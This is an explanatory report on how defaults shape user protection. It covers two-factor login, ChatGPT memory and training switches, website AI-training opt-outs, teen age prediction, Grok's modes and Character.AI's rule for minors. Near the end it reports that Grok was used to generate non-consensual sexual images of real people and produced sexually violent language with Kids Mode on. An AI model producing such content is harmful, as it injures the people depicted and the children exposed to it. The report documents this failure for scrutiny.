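Estimates of how widely two-factor login was used just before the default are uncertain. Weinert gives about 9% as the most optimistic measure, several times the 1.8% that Microsoft later published. The pandemic also pushed businesses towards two-factor login, so the default doesn't explain the whole rise. But Microsoft attributes more than half of the use in 2023 to the defaults, or at least 18 of the 37 percentage points. By comparison, making the protection free had added about one point.

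More than 80% of new organisations leave Microsoft's security defaults on, and more than 94% of existing ones do. The rate is probably higher among existing organisations because of how Microsoft picked them. According to Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, it started with those that had never changed their security settings and weren't using older software that the defaults would block. Administrators got an email and then a sign-in prompt that they could put off for up to 14 days or refuse.

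An organisation can turn the defaults off and still be protected. Only a few hundred of the first 60,000 new organisations opted out, mostly to use Conditional Access, a tool for setting more detailed login rules that can also require a second factor. Employees can't turn the defaults off, so the retention rates reflect only what administrators accept.

Microsoft reports that organisations with the defaults on have 80% fewer compromised accounts than those without. The two groups aren't alike, and the defaults also block older login methods that attackers exploit, so the second factor may not account for the whole difference. But Weinert says that organisations without security staff, for which Microsoft designed the defaults, are often the ones attackers compromise most. If so, the comparison could understate the benefit. Its exact size is uncertain, but Google's figure and Microsoft's results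 for consumer accounts also suggest a benefit.

Defaults work better for account security than for home broadband filters because an attacker with a stolen password still has to get past the second factor at login, while a teenager looking for pornography can use another connection. Google and Microsoft also benefit from having fewer hacked accounts, so unlike the banks that sold overdraft coverage, they have no reason to persuade customers to give up the protection.

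Microsoft has since gone beyond defaults for some business customers. It says it began requiring two-factor login for Azure, its cloud computing platform, in October 2024.

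## How many chatbot users change memory, history and training settings?

No AI company appears to have published how many people turn off a chatbot's memory or stop it from training on their chats. When researchers ask users, few say they have changed the training setting. In the British survey by Malki and colleagues, 7.1% of chatbot users said they had, compared with 14% in an American study of people who talk to chatbots about their feelings. There doesn't seem to be a survey figure for memory.

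Google and Microsoft could turn on two-factor login for millions of people without overriding many real preferences, because almost nobody wants a stranger in their account. Turning off chatbot memory by default would override more preferences, because plenty of people like a chatbot that remembers them.

### What each setting does

ChatGPT has separate controls for training, memory and history, which are easy to confuse. The training switch is labelled "Improve the model for everyone".

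OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two kinds of memory. Saved memories are details, such as a food allergy, that ChatGPT stores at the user's request or on its own. Reference to chat history lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations without a fixed list of details.

Each control leaves something in place. The table draws on that page and OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

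| What the user does | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off training | OpenAI doesn't train on new chats | Chat history and memory |
| Turns off reference to chat history | OpenAI deletes what ChatGPT had derived from past chats within 30 days | The chats themselves and any saved memories |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it to personalise replies | The chat in which the user mentioned it |
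| Deletes a chat | It disappears at once, and OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days | Any saved memory made from it |
| Uses a temporary chat | The chat stays out of the history, creates no memories and isn't used for training | A copy for up to 30 days |

Someone who regrets telling ChatGPT about a diagnosis has to delete both the saved memory and the chat, then check the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Turning memory off isn't enough, because ChatGPT can build new memories from the old chats if the person later turns memory back on.

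The training switch has exceptions too. If a user has turned training off but gives a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Voice conversations and some of the material people share with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, each have a separate training control.

When OpenAI introduced memory, its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* recommended temporary chats for conversations without memory. A temporary chat can now use existing memories unless the user picks "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message, and anyone who learned the original rule could easily get this wrong. BYU, an American university, points out in its guidance on ChatGPT that users also have to select a temporary chat every time, whereas the training switch stays off once they turn it off.

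### The defaults people start with

Training is on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts and off by default for business and university accounts. A company with a legal department can refuse a contract that lets OpenAI train on its documents, while most individuals never negotiate terms. The different defaults suggest that OpenAI can run its business without training on a customer's chats when the customer insists.

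BGR, a technology news site, reported that saved memories were on by default everywhere except the EU, where they were off. OpenAI's help page on memory doesn't give the default for adults.

OpenAI's rivals also appear to use chats for training unless the user objects. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found this in the privacy policies of all six American developers it examined, including the makers of Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and Copilot.

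Unlike the others, Anthropic generally did not train Claude on consumers' chats until August 2025, when it announced that it would start and asked each user whether to allow it. New users chose when they signed up. Existing users saw a pop-up about updated terms with a large "Accept" button. Below the button, in smaller print, was a switch that allowed training and was already turned on. These users could postpone the decision for some weeks, but then had to make it to keep using Claude.

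If users left the same switch on, Anthropic could keep their chats for up to five years, compared with 30 days if they turned it off.

Reporters at The Verge and TechCrunch criticised the layout because people could press "Accept" without noticing that they were agreeing to training. Every active user had to see the screen, which was an advantage over a switch in a settings menu. But the answer was already filled in, so it wasn't an active choice. It was closer to the pre-ticked box that TalkTalk used for its broadband filter, except that Anthropic's default favoured the company's own use of the data. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many users turned the switch off. That figure would be valuable because hardly any other AI company has asked all its users this question at once.

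The wording of a switch may also affect how many people use it. OpenAI's was once called "Chat History & Training", and users who turned it off lost their chat history. BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade* describes how OpenAI separated the two functions and renamed the training switch "Improve the model for everyone". Users could then opt out of training without giving up their history. But the new name doesn't mention training or personal data, and it makes turning the switch off sound a little selfish.

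### What users say they have done

The most detailed figures come from Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*. They audited 87 chatbot apps and found nine kinds of privacy and security control. They recruited 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month, showed each participant four of the nine controls, and asked whether they had used those controls in their own emotional conversations.

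| Control | Share of those shown it who had used it |
|---|---|
| Deleting a conversation | 46% |
| Using the chatbot without logging in | 35% |
| Deleting the account and all its data | 25% |
| Stopping training on chats | 14% |
| Processing chats only on the user's own device | 4% |

About 157 people saw each control, so sampling error alone gives the training figure a range of roughly 9% to 19%. The participants had all talked to a chatbot about their feelings, so they had more to keep private than most users, which may explain why the figure is higher than the 7.1% in Britain. Some answers look doubtful. It would be surprising if a quarter of people who still use a chatbot every month had really deleted an entire account, and some of them may have meant that they deleted their chats.

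Even so, faulty recall can't explain such a large gap between how many people delete conversations and how many turn off training. People delete a conversation when they can see it and regret it, and it disappears from the screen. Turning off training has no visible effect, and people have to think of it before they say anything private.

Kwesi and colleagues also asked how each control would change people's sense of protection. The training switch did worst, with odds of a higher rating about a quarter of those for deletion. They sometimes describe such controls as reducing people's willingness to use a chatbot, which overstates the result. Their statistical model compares each control with a delete button, so a switch that reassures people less than a delete button may still reassure them more than no switch at all.

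The written answers help explain the low rating. Some participants didn't know whether training would affect only their own chatbot or everyone's. Others hadn't realised that companies might train on their chats until they read the question about the switch. About a third of all participants doubted that privacy controls would work as promised, and one in six no longer believed that any control could protect them. To use the switch, these people would need to know where to find it and have some reason to believe it works, such as an independent audit.

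### Protecting privacy without the settings

People who leave the settings alone may still protect themselves in other ways. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. The researchers chose half of them from states that ban abortion, where a record of these conversations might become evidence.

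Only three of the 18 had used their chatbot's privacy and security settings, for example by turning off memory or training, or by using temporary chats. But 15 had deliberately withheld information. They left out names or medical details, asked general questions instead of personal ones, or didn't ask at all. One woman wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage but decided against it because she didn't want to share that.

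The researchers picked participants for variety, so three out of 18 can't be used to estimate an uptake rate. But the contrast with the 15 suggests that a company can't treat low use of its privacy settings as proof that its users don't care about privacy. Withholding information is also safer than changing any setting, because neither a court nor a hacker can obtain what the user never typed. But the chatbot then gives vaguer answers, or none, to someone who may badly need them.

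Most participants in this study believed the company would probably keep copies of anything they deleted. That was partly true of OpenAI for several months in 2025, when a court order in a copyright case required it to keep chats users had deleted. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that users who had assumed those chats were gone reacted angrily. The order also covered temporary chats. OpenAI told consumers that the order didn't affect their choice about training.

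Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 Americans who had found a chatbot empathic. Most (defined as 12 to 15 people) said they did nothing to protect their privacy in such conversations, and almost all (16 to 20) said they shared more when the chatbot seemed to understand them. A few assumed, without good reason, that a company that had built an empathic chatbot would take better care of their data.

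The two studies recruited different kinds of people, so their results don't conflict. Someone asking about abortion in Texas has an obvious reason to be careful from the first message, while someone complaining about a bad day at work may have none, and may move on to more personal matters without ever seeing a need to check the settings.

### What Reddit posts and Google accounts add

*Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh, 2025) draws on about 2.5 million posts written on Reddit's ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and July 2024. Software picked out 30,240 of them (1.2%) as being about security or privacy. The researchers read a sample and described four attitudes: some users took precautions, some asked questions, some dismissed the risks and some had given up.

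They didn't count how many users held each attitude, and forum posts couldn't show what share of users turn off training. People who quietly turn it off have no reason to post about it, and neither do people who have never heard of the setting. The 1.2% doesn't measure concern either, since most posts on any forum are about something else.

The posts do show what puts people off. Some users complained that training was on by default, or that OpenAI had renamed the switch while guides still used the old name. Others suspected that turning off training would lose them features such as voice chat. Ali and colleagues found no difference in features between accounts with training on and off, but the belief still discourages users who hold it from turning training off.

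Google's activity controls offer a comparison from outside chatbots. They determine whether Google keeps a record of a person's searches, movements and YouTube viewing, and for how long. *Users' Activity Logs* (Alashwali, 2026) reanalysed August 2021 interviews with 30 Google users in Saudi Arabia. At that time, Google by default saved web activity for 18 months and YouTube activity for 36 months, and left location history off.

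Most participants had kept the defaults, yet most also said the retention periods were too long. The study is small and five years old, but unlike in an ordinary survey, participants logged in to their accounts during the interview and looked at their settings instead of relying on memory.

Their reasons had more to do with not disturbing a working product than with privacy. One person opened the settings only when something had gone wrong. Another feared that changing anything might break their email. Alashwali treats these answers as misconceptions, but the second is a sensible precaution for someone who doesn't know what a setting does. Telling such a person that they can undo a change might help more than explaining data retention again.

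Some participants thought they had protected themselves from Google's records by deleting their browser history or using private browsing. Deleting the history on a laptop doesn't delete the copy in a Google account. Similar mistakes are a problem for surveys of chatbot users, because someone who says they have "turned off history" may have changed a different setting, or a setting in a different program.

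### Website owners and AI training

The best measurement of how defaults affect opting out of AI training comes from websites. Site owners can ask AI companies not to train on their pages, usually by adding a line to robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may collect. For many owners, the company that hosts their site or runs their online shop writes this file.

In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked about 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. Depending on the country, 0.7% to 3.8% of the sites opted out of AI training, and defaults set by shop platforms and hosting companies accounted for 15% to 78% of those opt-outs.

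| Company | Opt-out setting | Share of its sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (shop platform) | On by default | 95% in Poland |
| Shoptet (shop platform) | On by default | 60% to 67% in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary |
| Cloudflare (web infrastructure) | Owner must turn it on | 0.3% to 2.1% |
| Squarespace (website builder) | Owner must turn it on | 0.2% |

Shoptet appears to have introduced its default only in August or September 2026. That default produced 78% of Czech opt-outs. Without it, 0.8% of Czech sites would have opted out instead of 3.8%.

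The companies have different kinds of customers, so the gaps between them aren't due to defaults alone. Shoptet's owners had also had only a few weeks to notice the change and reverse it. The 78% is probably too high for the Czech web as a whole, because Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that misses many sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of all Slovak addresses, defaults accounted for 30% of opt-outs, compared with 71% on the Slovak list from Common Crawl.

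These figures cover website owners and don't show how many chatbot users change their settings. A shop owner may want AI companies to collect the shop's public pages so that chatbots recommend it. Chatbot users have no such reason to share their private conversations. A website owner's opt-out is also only a request that AI companies may ignore, whereas OpenAI controls both the switch in ChatGPT and the training it is supposed to stop.

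The companies setting the defaults have different interests too. Shoptet doesn't train a large AI model on its customers' shops, so as far as is known it loses nothing by opting them out. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose training data by doing the same for their users. The website figures suggest how widely a protective default could apply if an AI company chose one, but they aren't evidence that a company would.

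### Why memory is a harder case than a filter

Few parents would object to a filter that keeps sexual roleplay from a 13-year-old. Memory is harder to judge because the same stored information can help a person at one time and upset or expose them at another. Cao and colleagues interviewed a woman who had lost her father and found it comforting that the chatbot remembered what she had said about her grief. Another bereaved participant asked a chatbot for a quick answer and found it jarring when it responded with sympathy, apparently because of an earlier chat.

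Kwesi and colleagues found the same tension. Participants thought a chatbot with a memory switch would be about as helpful as one with a delete button, but they felt less protected by the switch. Many valued not having to re-explain their situation each time, and one compared using a chatbot without memory to seeing a new therapist at every session. As an example of memory's practical benefits, OpenAI describes a vegetarian who mentions their diet once and doesn't have to repeat it whenever they ask for a recipe.

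These benefits are easy to notice, while most of the risks depend on later events. A woman who leaves memory on might ask about abortion out of curiosity and have a miscarriage months later. One participant interviewed by Kaleva and colleagues worried about a nearly identical situation, in which someone would see the earlier question and conclude she had ended the pregnancy. Another shared an account with her partner, and the chatbot revealed the partner's health information to her. She found it funny, but in a less happy relationship it could have been dangerous.

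The product can also change after someone has chosen a setting. When OpenAI launched memory in 2024, it depended largely on people telling ChatGPT to remember something, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that by May 2026, the default model was drawing more on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user had connected it, Gmail. Someone who accepted memory in 2024 agreed to a much narrower feature than they have now. If they never went back to the settings, their account would still show memory as on and would be counted as continued approval.

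Turning memory off has small drawbacks that people notice straight away. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company's annual summary works only for users who have both saved memories and reference to chat history turned on. Losing a playful summary is trivial compared with exposing a medical secret, but users who turn memory off are certain to lose the summary, while the exposure may never happen.

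It is therefore hard to say what the default for memory should be. Carroll and colleagues' rule for deciding between a default and an active choice doesn't settle the question, because people want different things from memory but also know too little about it to choose well. People asked at sign-up wouldn't yet know what they would tell the chatbot. A company could instead start with memory off and ask after a few weeks, when people could look at their own chats and judge what they would want it to keep. It could ask again whenever memory gained access to a new source, such as email.

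ChatGPT can list sources below a reply, such as a past chat or an email that it used to personalise the answer. OpenAI warns that the list may not include everything that shaped the reply, but it can still show users what memory does in practice. For example, someone who asks about holidays might see an old conversation about their health listed as a source, which they could hardly have predicted when they first left memory on.

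The default for training is easier to judge. A user who turns off training keeps their history, memories and the same features, and gives up only a tiny contribution to future models. Some people are happy to make that contribution. One participant in the reproductive health study compared it to letting a research assistant take notes at a doctor's appointment, though a patient would normally expect the doctor to ask first.

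## Who gets the protective default in a chatbot?

A company can give teenagers stricter defaults than adults only if it knows which users are teenagers. OpenAI relies on users' stated ages and on age prediction, and either can be wrong. If OpenAI mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult, the teenager misses the teen protections, while adults mistaken for teenagers get a restricted version of ChatGPT. Google's SafeSearch has a similar weakness, since a child who is signed out gets the adult default.

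### What ChatGPT for Teens consists of

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes it as a bundle of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface changes that apply when OpenAI knows or suspects that the account holder is between 13 and 17. It isn't a separate app or model. A classifier is software that sorts things into categories, such as messages that may concern self-harm and messages that don't.

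The best-known setting is the filter for sensitive content, which is a locked default for teenagers. OpenAI also has stricter rules for conversations with them, under which the model should not use romantic language, imply that it has feelings, or take part in even mild sexual or violent role-play. The interface suggests schoolwork topics, reminds teenagers to take breaks, and warns them before they upload some images. ChatGPT may suggest study mode when a teen seems to be looking for a shortcut through an assignment.

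Most of this protection ends when the account holder turns 18. OpenAI then automatically turns off the sensitive content filter and ends any link to a parent's account, but leaves other settings as they were. The filter, which was locked on before, becomes opt-in. OpenAI could learn a lot by counting how many people turn it back on. A high number would be good evidence that they had valued the filter, though a low number would partly reflect the new default.

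### Three routes into the teen version

The simplest way to decide who gets the protective default is by stated age. ChatGPT gives the teen version to anyone who says they are between 13 and 17. This depends on honesty, although a child who lies a little may still get some protection. A 10-year-old who claims to be 13 gets the teen version, even though OpenAI's rules don't allow children that young to use ChatGPT. If the same child claims to be 20, they start as an adult.

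The second route is age verification. A user proves their age to Persona, a company that checks identities for OpenAI, and ChatGPT applies the version that matches the result. Mostly adults use this route, because it gets them out of the teen version.

Age prediction is the third, and it is meant to catch teenagers who gave a false date of birth. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* list the signals that the software uses:

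- the age the user stated
- how long the account has existed
- the times of day when the user is active
- how the person uses the account over time
- the general topics they talk about

Each of these signals alone is weak evidence of a user's age. Many adults, including teachers, ask about algebra at four in the afternoon. The software has to combine several signals, which take time to collect. Its estimate can also change, so an account that has been in the adult version for months may move to the teen version.

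When that happens, the user gets an email and a prompt in ChatGPT, and the account stays open. An adult who wants the restrictions lifted opens the account settings, selects "Verify age" and follows Persona's instructions. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes them within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. After a user verifies their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

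TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults who were mistaken for teenagers by the software and saw the age check as an invasion of privacy. They can skip the check and keep using ChatGPT, but only with the teen protections on. Other adults will presumably never appeal because they don't notice the change or never get round to it, just as people leave other defaults alone.

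The appeal could also let some teenagers out of the protective default. A face check might misclassify a 17-year-old as an adult, or an older brother might pose for the selfie. OpenAI stops predicting an account's age once it is verified, so the age prediction system would not later correct the mistake.

### How many people would the errors affect?

Age prediction can fail in two ways. The miss rate is the share of teenagers whom the software classifies as adults, and the false-alarm rate is the share of adults whom it classifies as teenagers. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's accounts belong to teenagers and the other 900 to adults. The company can adjust how readily the software classifies someone as a teenager.

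| | Less ready to call someone a teenager | More ready to call someone a teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 12% | 4% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 15% |
| Teenagers without protection | 12 | 4 |
| Adults with restrictions | 45 | 135 |
| Adults as a share of accounts in the teen version | 34% | 58% |

With the second setting, the company protects eight more teenagers and restricts 90 more adults, or about 11 for each extra teenager. Because there are nine times as many adults as teenagers, more than half the accounts in the teen version belong to adults, even though the software judges 85% of adults correctly.

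Whether 11 adults per teenager is too many depends on how much harm each mistake does. An adult in the teen version can still use ChatGPT for most things and can appeal with a selfie. A missed teenager may go without protections when they need them most, but many missed teenagers will never have a conversation where the protections matter. If the teen version took away something adults badly needed, the first setting would look much better.

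A company also has a financial interest in where it sets the threshold. OpenAI shows ads to adults on its free tier and its Go subscription but not to teenagers, so it earns no ad revenue from accounts it moves to the teen version. That gives it a reason to accept more misses, though there is no sign that it has chosen its threshold that way. The lawsuits give it a reason to accept fewer. By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight that blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

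In the example, teenagers get the protective default only through age prediction. If 60 of the 100 teenagers gave their real age, the software would have to find only the other 40. At a miss rate of 12%, about five would go unprotected instead of 12. But teenagers who lie about their age may be harder to spot than the rest, especially if they are older or use ChatGPT much as adults do.

### What is known about OpenAI's error rate

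The 12% in the example comes from a Wall Street Journal report. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites the report as saying that OpenAI's system at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. About 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week, so at that rate 12 million of them would get the adult version. The real number could be much smaller if the 12% was calculated without using the ages that teenagers had stated. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

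The Next Web instead gives an error rate of about 10%, which it interprets as one in ten users. In the example, that would be 100 accounts, compared with 12 if the software misclassified 12% of teenagers. The two outlets may be describing the same internal tests, but the Journal's version is easier to interpret because it specifies which mistake the software made. Both figures date from March 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI says it keeps refining the system.

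The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, looked for the same kind of mistake in its tests of ChatGPT for Teens. Its testers registered some accounts as belonging to adults and used them over many days. The institute reports that none of these accounts ever moved to the teen version, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

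OpenAI replies in *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) that its system deliberately requires several signals and can take up to two weeks to reach a prediction. Until then, OpenAI says, users get extra content protections that are weaker than those in the teen version. OpenAI also disputes that the institute's tests show how its safeguards work in practice.

The institute's result doesn't give a miss rate. Testers who send prepared messages from new accounts don't build up the months of homework and late-night chats that a real 13-year-old does, and "many days" may have been less than two weeks. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, so the institute has no obvious reason to be hard on OpenAI.

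Even by OpenAI's own description, though, a 13-year-old who signs up as an adult can spend two weeks with weaker protections after stating their real age. OpenAI has some reason not to move a whole account to the teen version because of a single sentence. That would be a mistake if the user were a novelist writing as a 13-year-old, a parent typing a child's question word for word, or a child briefly borrowing a parent's phone.

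When a user says they are 13, ChatGPT could apply the teen protections to that conversation and leave the account's age category alone until it had more evidence. This would annoy a novelist writing as a 13-year-old, but it would make a borrowed phone safer for a child. It seems a better compromise than waiting, because few adults have any reason to tell a chatbot that they are 13, and a child who volunteers their age is no longer trying to hide it.

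TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that an earlier FOSI test, run in November 2025 with a simulated teen account, also found weaknesses in how ChatGPT established age, as well as delays before safeguards took effect. OpenAI has changed the product substantially since then, so the institute's later tests are better evidence of how it works now.

### ChatGPT's adult content option

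A teenager whom the system fails to identify as a minor is worse off the more the adult version allows. At present, ChatGPT restricts erotic content for adults as well as teenagers, so a 15-year-old in the adult version is still kept from some of what their parents might fear. OpenAI planned to loosen that restriction for adults.

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". The option would have covered text but not images, audio or video. OpenAI first planned it for December, then for early 2026. In March 2026 it postponed the option without setting a new date.

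Age prediction was one of the reasons. OpenAI's wellbeing council of eight outside experts unanimously opposed the plan, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get access. According to The Next Web, engineers also had trouble training the model to write erotica without producing illegal scenarios, and some investors thought the likely revenue was too small to justify the risk.

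The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that OpenAI still intended to launch the mode eventually. It had no launch date in September 2026, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

For now, an adult can make ChatGPT more cautious by turning on the sensitive content filter but has no setting that allows erotica. The planned erotica option would have let adults remove a restriction that applies to everyone. It would also have made each error in age prediction more serious, without changing the error rate.

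### Grok's modes

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, has gone much further. Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* describes "sexy" and "unhinged" chat modes, an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting, and a flirtatious animated companion that strips on command. *Are AI Platforms Safe for Kids?*, a guide for parents from Educate and Empower Kids, found that three of Grok's companions were rated 18+ but had only a minimal age check.

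Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026) reports January 2026 tests of Grok's mobile app, website and X account. The website did not check ages. The app, which Apple's store rated as suitable from 13, asked users their age and restricted those who said they were under 18. Common Sense Media concluded that Grok did not effectively identify teenagers.

If Grok accepts whatever age people give, it misses every teenager who claims to be an adult. In the earlier example, where 40 of the 100 teenagers lied, all 40 would go unprotected. If the chatbot also used age prediction with a miss rate of 12%, only about five would. Even fairly inaccurate age prediction can therefore protect many more teenagers than relying on stated age alone.

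Grok also has an opt-in protection called Kids Mode. Parents could turn it on in the app but not on the website or X, according to *‘Among the worst we’ve seen’*, a news report on the tests. A child could get around it by opening a browser. The testers also got sexually violent language from Grok with Kids Mode on, so even the few families who found the setting may have gotten little protection from it.

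The table compares who controls the content protections on ChatGPT, Grok and Character.AI. The Grok entries describe the product in January 2026, and xAI may have changed it since.

| Product | Protection | Initial state | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Teens | Sensitive content filter | On | A linked parent, but not the teen |
| ChatGPT after a teen turns 18 | Sensitive content filter | Off | The user |
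| ChatGPT for everyone | Restrictions on erotic content | On | OpenAI only |
| Grok app | Restrictions for users who say they are under 18 | On | No setting, but a false age avoids them |
| Grok app | Kids Mode | Off | A parent |
| Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s | On | Character.AI only |

Some of the people Grok has harmed don't use it. Common Sense Media reports that from summer 2025 people used Grok's account on X to make sexual images of real people, mostly women and girls, without their consent. By early January 2026, requests for sexually suggestive or undressed images averaged nearly 6,700 an hour. Only a restriction that applies to every user can protect the person in the photograph, because the person making the request can turn off an optional filter.

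### Character.AI's rule for minors

Character.AI, which lets people talk to fictional characters, chose to bar minors from its main feature instead of adding another setting. In October 2025, after families of teenage users had sued it, the company announced that people under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit. Minors could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters.

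Parents no longer had to find Character.AI's parental tools for this protection to apply. Uptake among accounts that the company recognises as minors' should therefore be close to 100%, without anyone opting in. But parents can't make an exception for a mature 17-year-old, as they could with a locked default that they control.

Character.AI still has to identify minors to enforce the rule, so it announced new age checks at the same time. The rule may make identifying them harder, because teenagers who give their real age can't chat, whereas on ChatGPT they lose fairly little. Suppose that 40 of 100 teenagers claim to be adults when a chatbot only filters content, but 80 do so when it bans them from chatting. If the age checks miss 12% of these teenagers in both cases, the number who get the adult version rises from about five to about ten.

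The ban would still stop about 90 of the 100 from having open-ended chats, which is more protection than any filter could offer. It would also take away something some of them valued. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey that TechRepublic cites, 33% of teenagers who used AI companions had at least once chosen one over a real person for an important or serious conversation. The ban may have been a real loss for some of those teenagers, even if it relieved their parents, and that is a good argument for phasing it in.

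Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to go further than Character.AI did and keep everyone under 18 off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares keeping teenagers away from AI to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until they turned 18. OpenAI also reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week to learn, find information, build skills or get things done.

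That figure includes any teenager who looked something up once, so it doesn't show that most of their use is schoolwork. But teenagers would lose more from a ban on ChatGPT than from a ban on an app for talking to fictional characters, because they use ChatGPT for many more things. A ban would also depend on the same age checks. A 13-year-old whose account OpenAI mistakes for an adult's would keep using the adult version, while one who had given their real age would lose access.

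## How much protection does a switched-on setting give?

A safety setting protects someone only if it is on for that person and works when they need it. The share of at-risk users it protects is therefore the product of two numbers:

share protected = coverage × reliability

The share of at-risk users a setting protects is its coverage multiplied by its reliability. Coverage is the share of those users who have the setting on, and reliability is the chance that it works when one of them needs it. Suppose a chatbot has an opt-in filter that covers 5% of at-risk teenagers and works 80% of the time. It protects 4% of them. If the company instead turns on a less reliable filter by default, covering 87% of at-risk teenagers but working 40% of the time, that filter protects about 35%.

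At 5% coverage, even a perfect filter would protect only 5% of at-risk teenagers. The default filter, with 87% coverage, would protect more of them even if it worked only 6% of the time. Once coverage is high, improving reliability helps more than extending coverage. Raising coverage from 87% to 100% would protect another 5% of at-risk teenagers, while doubling the filter's reliability would protect another 35%. ChatGPT's content safeguards are now on by default for teenagers, so their value depends largely on how well they work.

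### When at-risk families opt in less

Coverage, the share of at-risk users who have a setting on, can be lower than uptake, the share of all eligible accounts that have it on. Suppose 10,000 teenagers use the imaginary chatbot, 500 of them have the opt-in filter on, and 1,000 of them are at risk. Uptake is 5%, but if only 20 of the 1,000 at-risk teenagers have the filter on, coverage is 2%. The table shows how this selection effect changes protection. All the figures are invented.

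| Version of the filter | Coverage | Reliability | Protected, out of 1,000 at-risk teens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in, all families equally likely to use it | 5% | 80% | 40 |
| Opt-in, at-risk families less likely to use it | 2% | 80% | 16 |
| On by default, all teens equally likely to keep it | 87% | 40% | 348 |
| On by default, at-risk teens more likely to avoid it | 80% | 40% | 320 |

The selection effect removes more than half of the opt-in filter's benefit but less than a tenth of the default filter's, because a filter that is on by default still covers most of the families who would never have turned it on themselves.

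The security company Bitdefender reports that critics of ChatGPT's parental controls argue at-risk teenagers might refuse to link their accounts. That is plausible, since a teenager who confides in a chatbot about self-harm has an obvious reason to keep a parent out. But some parents will link accounts because they are worried, which would increase the share of at-risk teenagers who are covered. OpenAI could find out which effect is larger by comparing how often its systems detect a crisis on linked and unlinked accounts.

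Coverage also depends on parents knowing that their child uses a chatbot. In *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), Torney told US senators that only 37% of teenage users' parents knew, so parents acting on their own could link at most 37% of those teenagers' accounts.

### Parental alerts on ChatGPT for Teens

The most detailed public evidence on reliability comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 7 October. The institute's testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before OpenAI launched the teen version in August and half afterwards, using the same tests and the same kinds of accounts both times.

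ChatGPT's parental alerts require a linked account and cover suicide, self-harm, violence and, since September 2026, disordered eating. To find out what triggers an alert, the testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's, and posed as four invented teenagers. One was suicidal, one was harming herself and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. The testers made the danger explicit within the first few messages but received no alerts.

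Accounts that the testers had used for weeks did produce alerts, but only four in all. Before the launch, one account produced two alerts in 990 prompts, which arrived three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, another account produced two in 450 prompts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating. Each arrived within an hour of the testing on that topic.

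In a 450-prompt test of ChatGPT's teen safety settings, the account produced one timely parent alert for suicide and self-harm and one for disordered eating. Counted by topic, that is close to what OpenAI had promised. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) suggests that the alerts worked only 0.4% of the time, but 450 is the wrong denominator. Psychiatrists had judged that only 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, the prompts covered conditions for which OpenAI doesn't promise alerts, and a parent doesn't need a new alert for every message.

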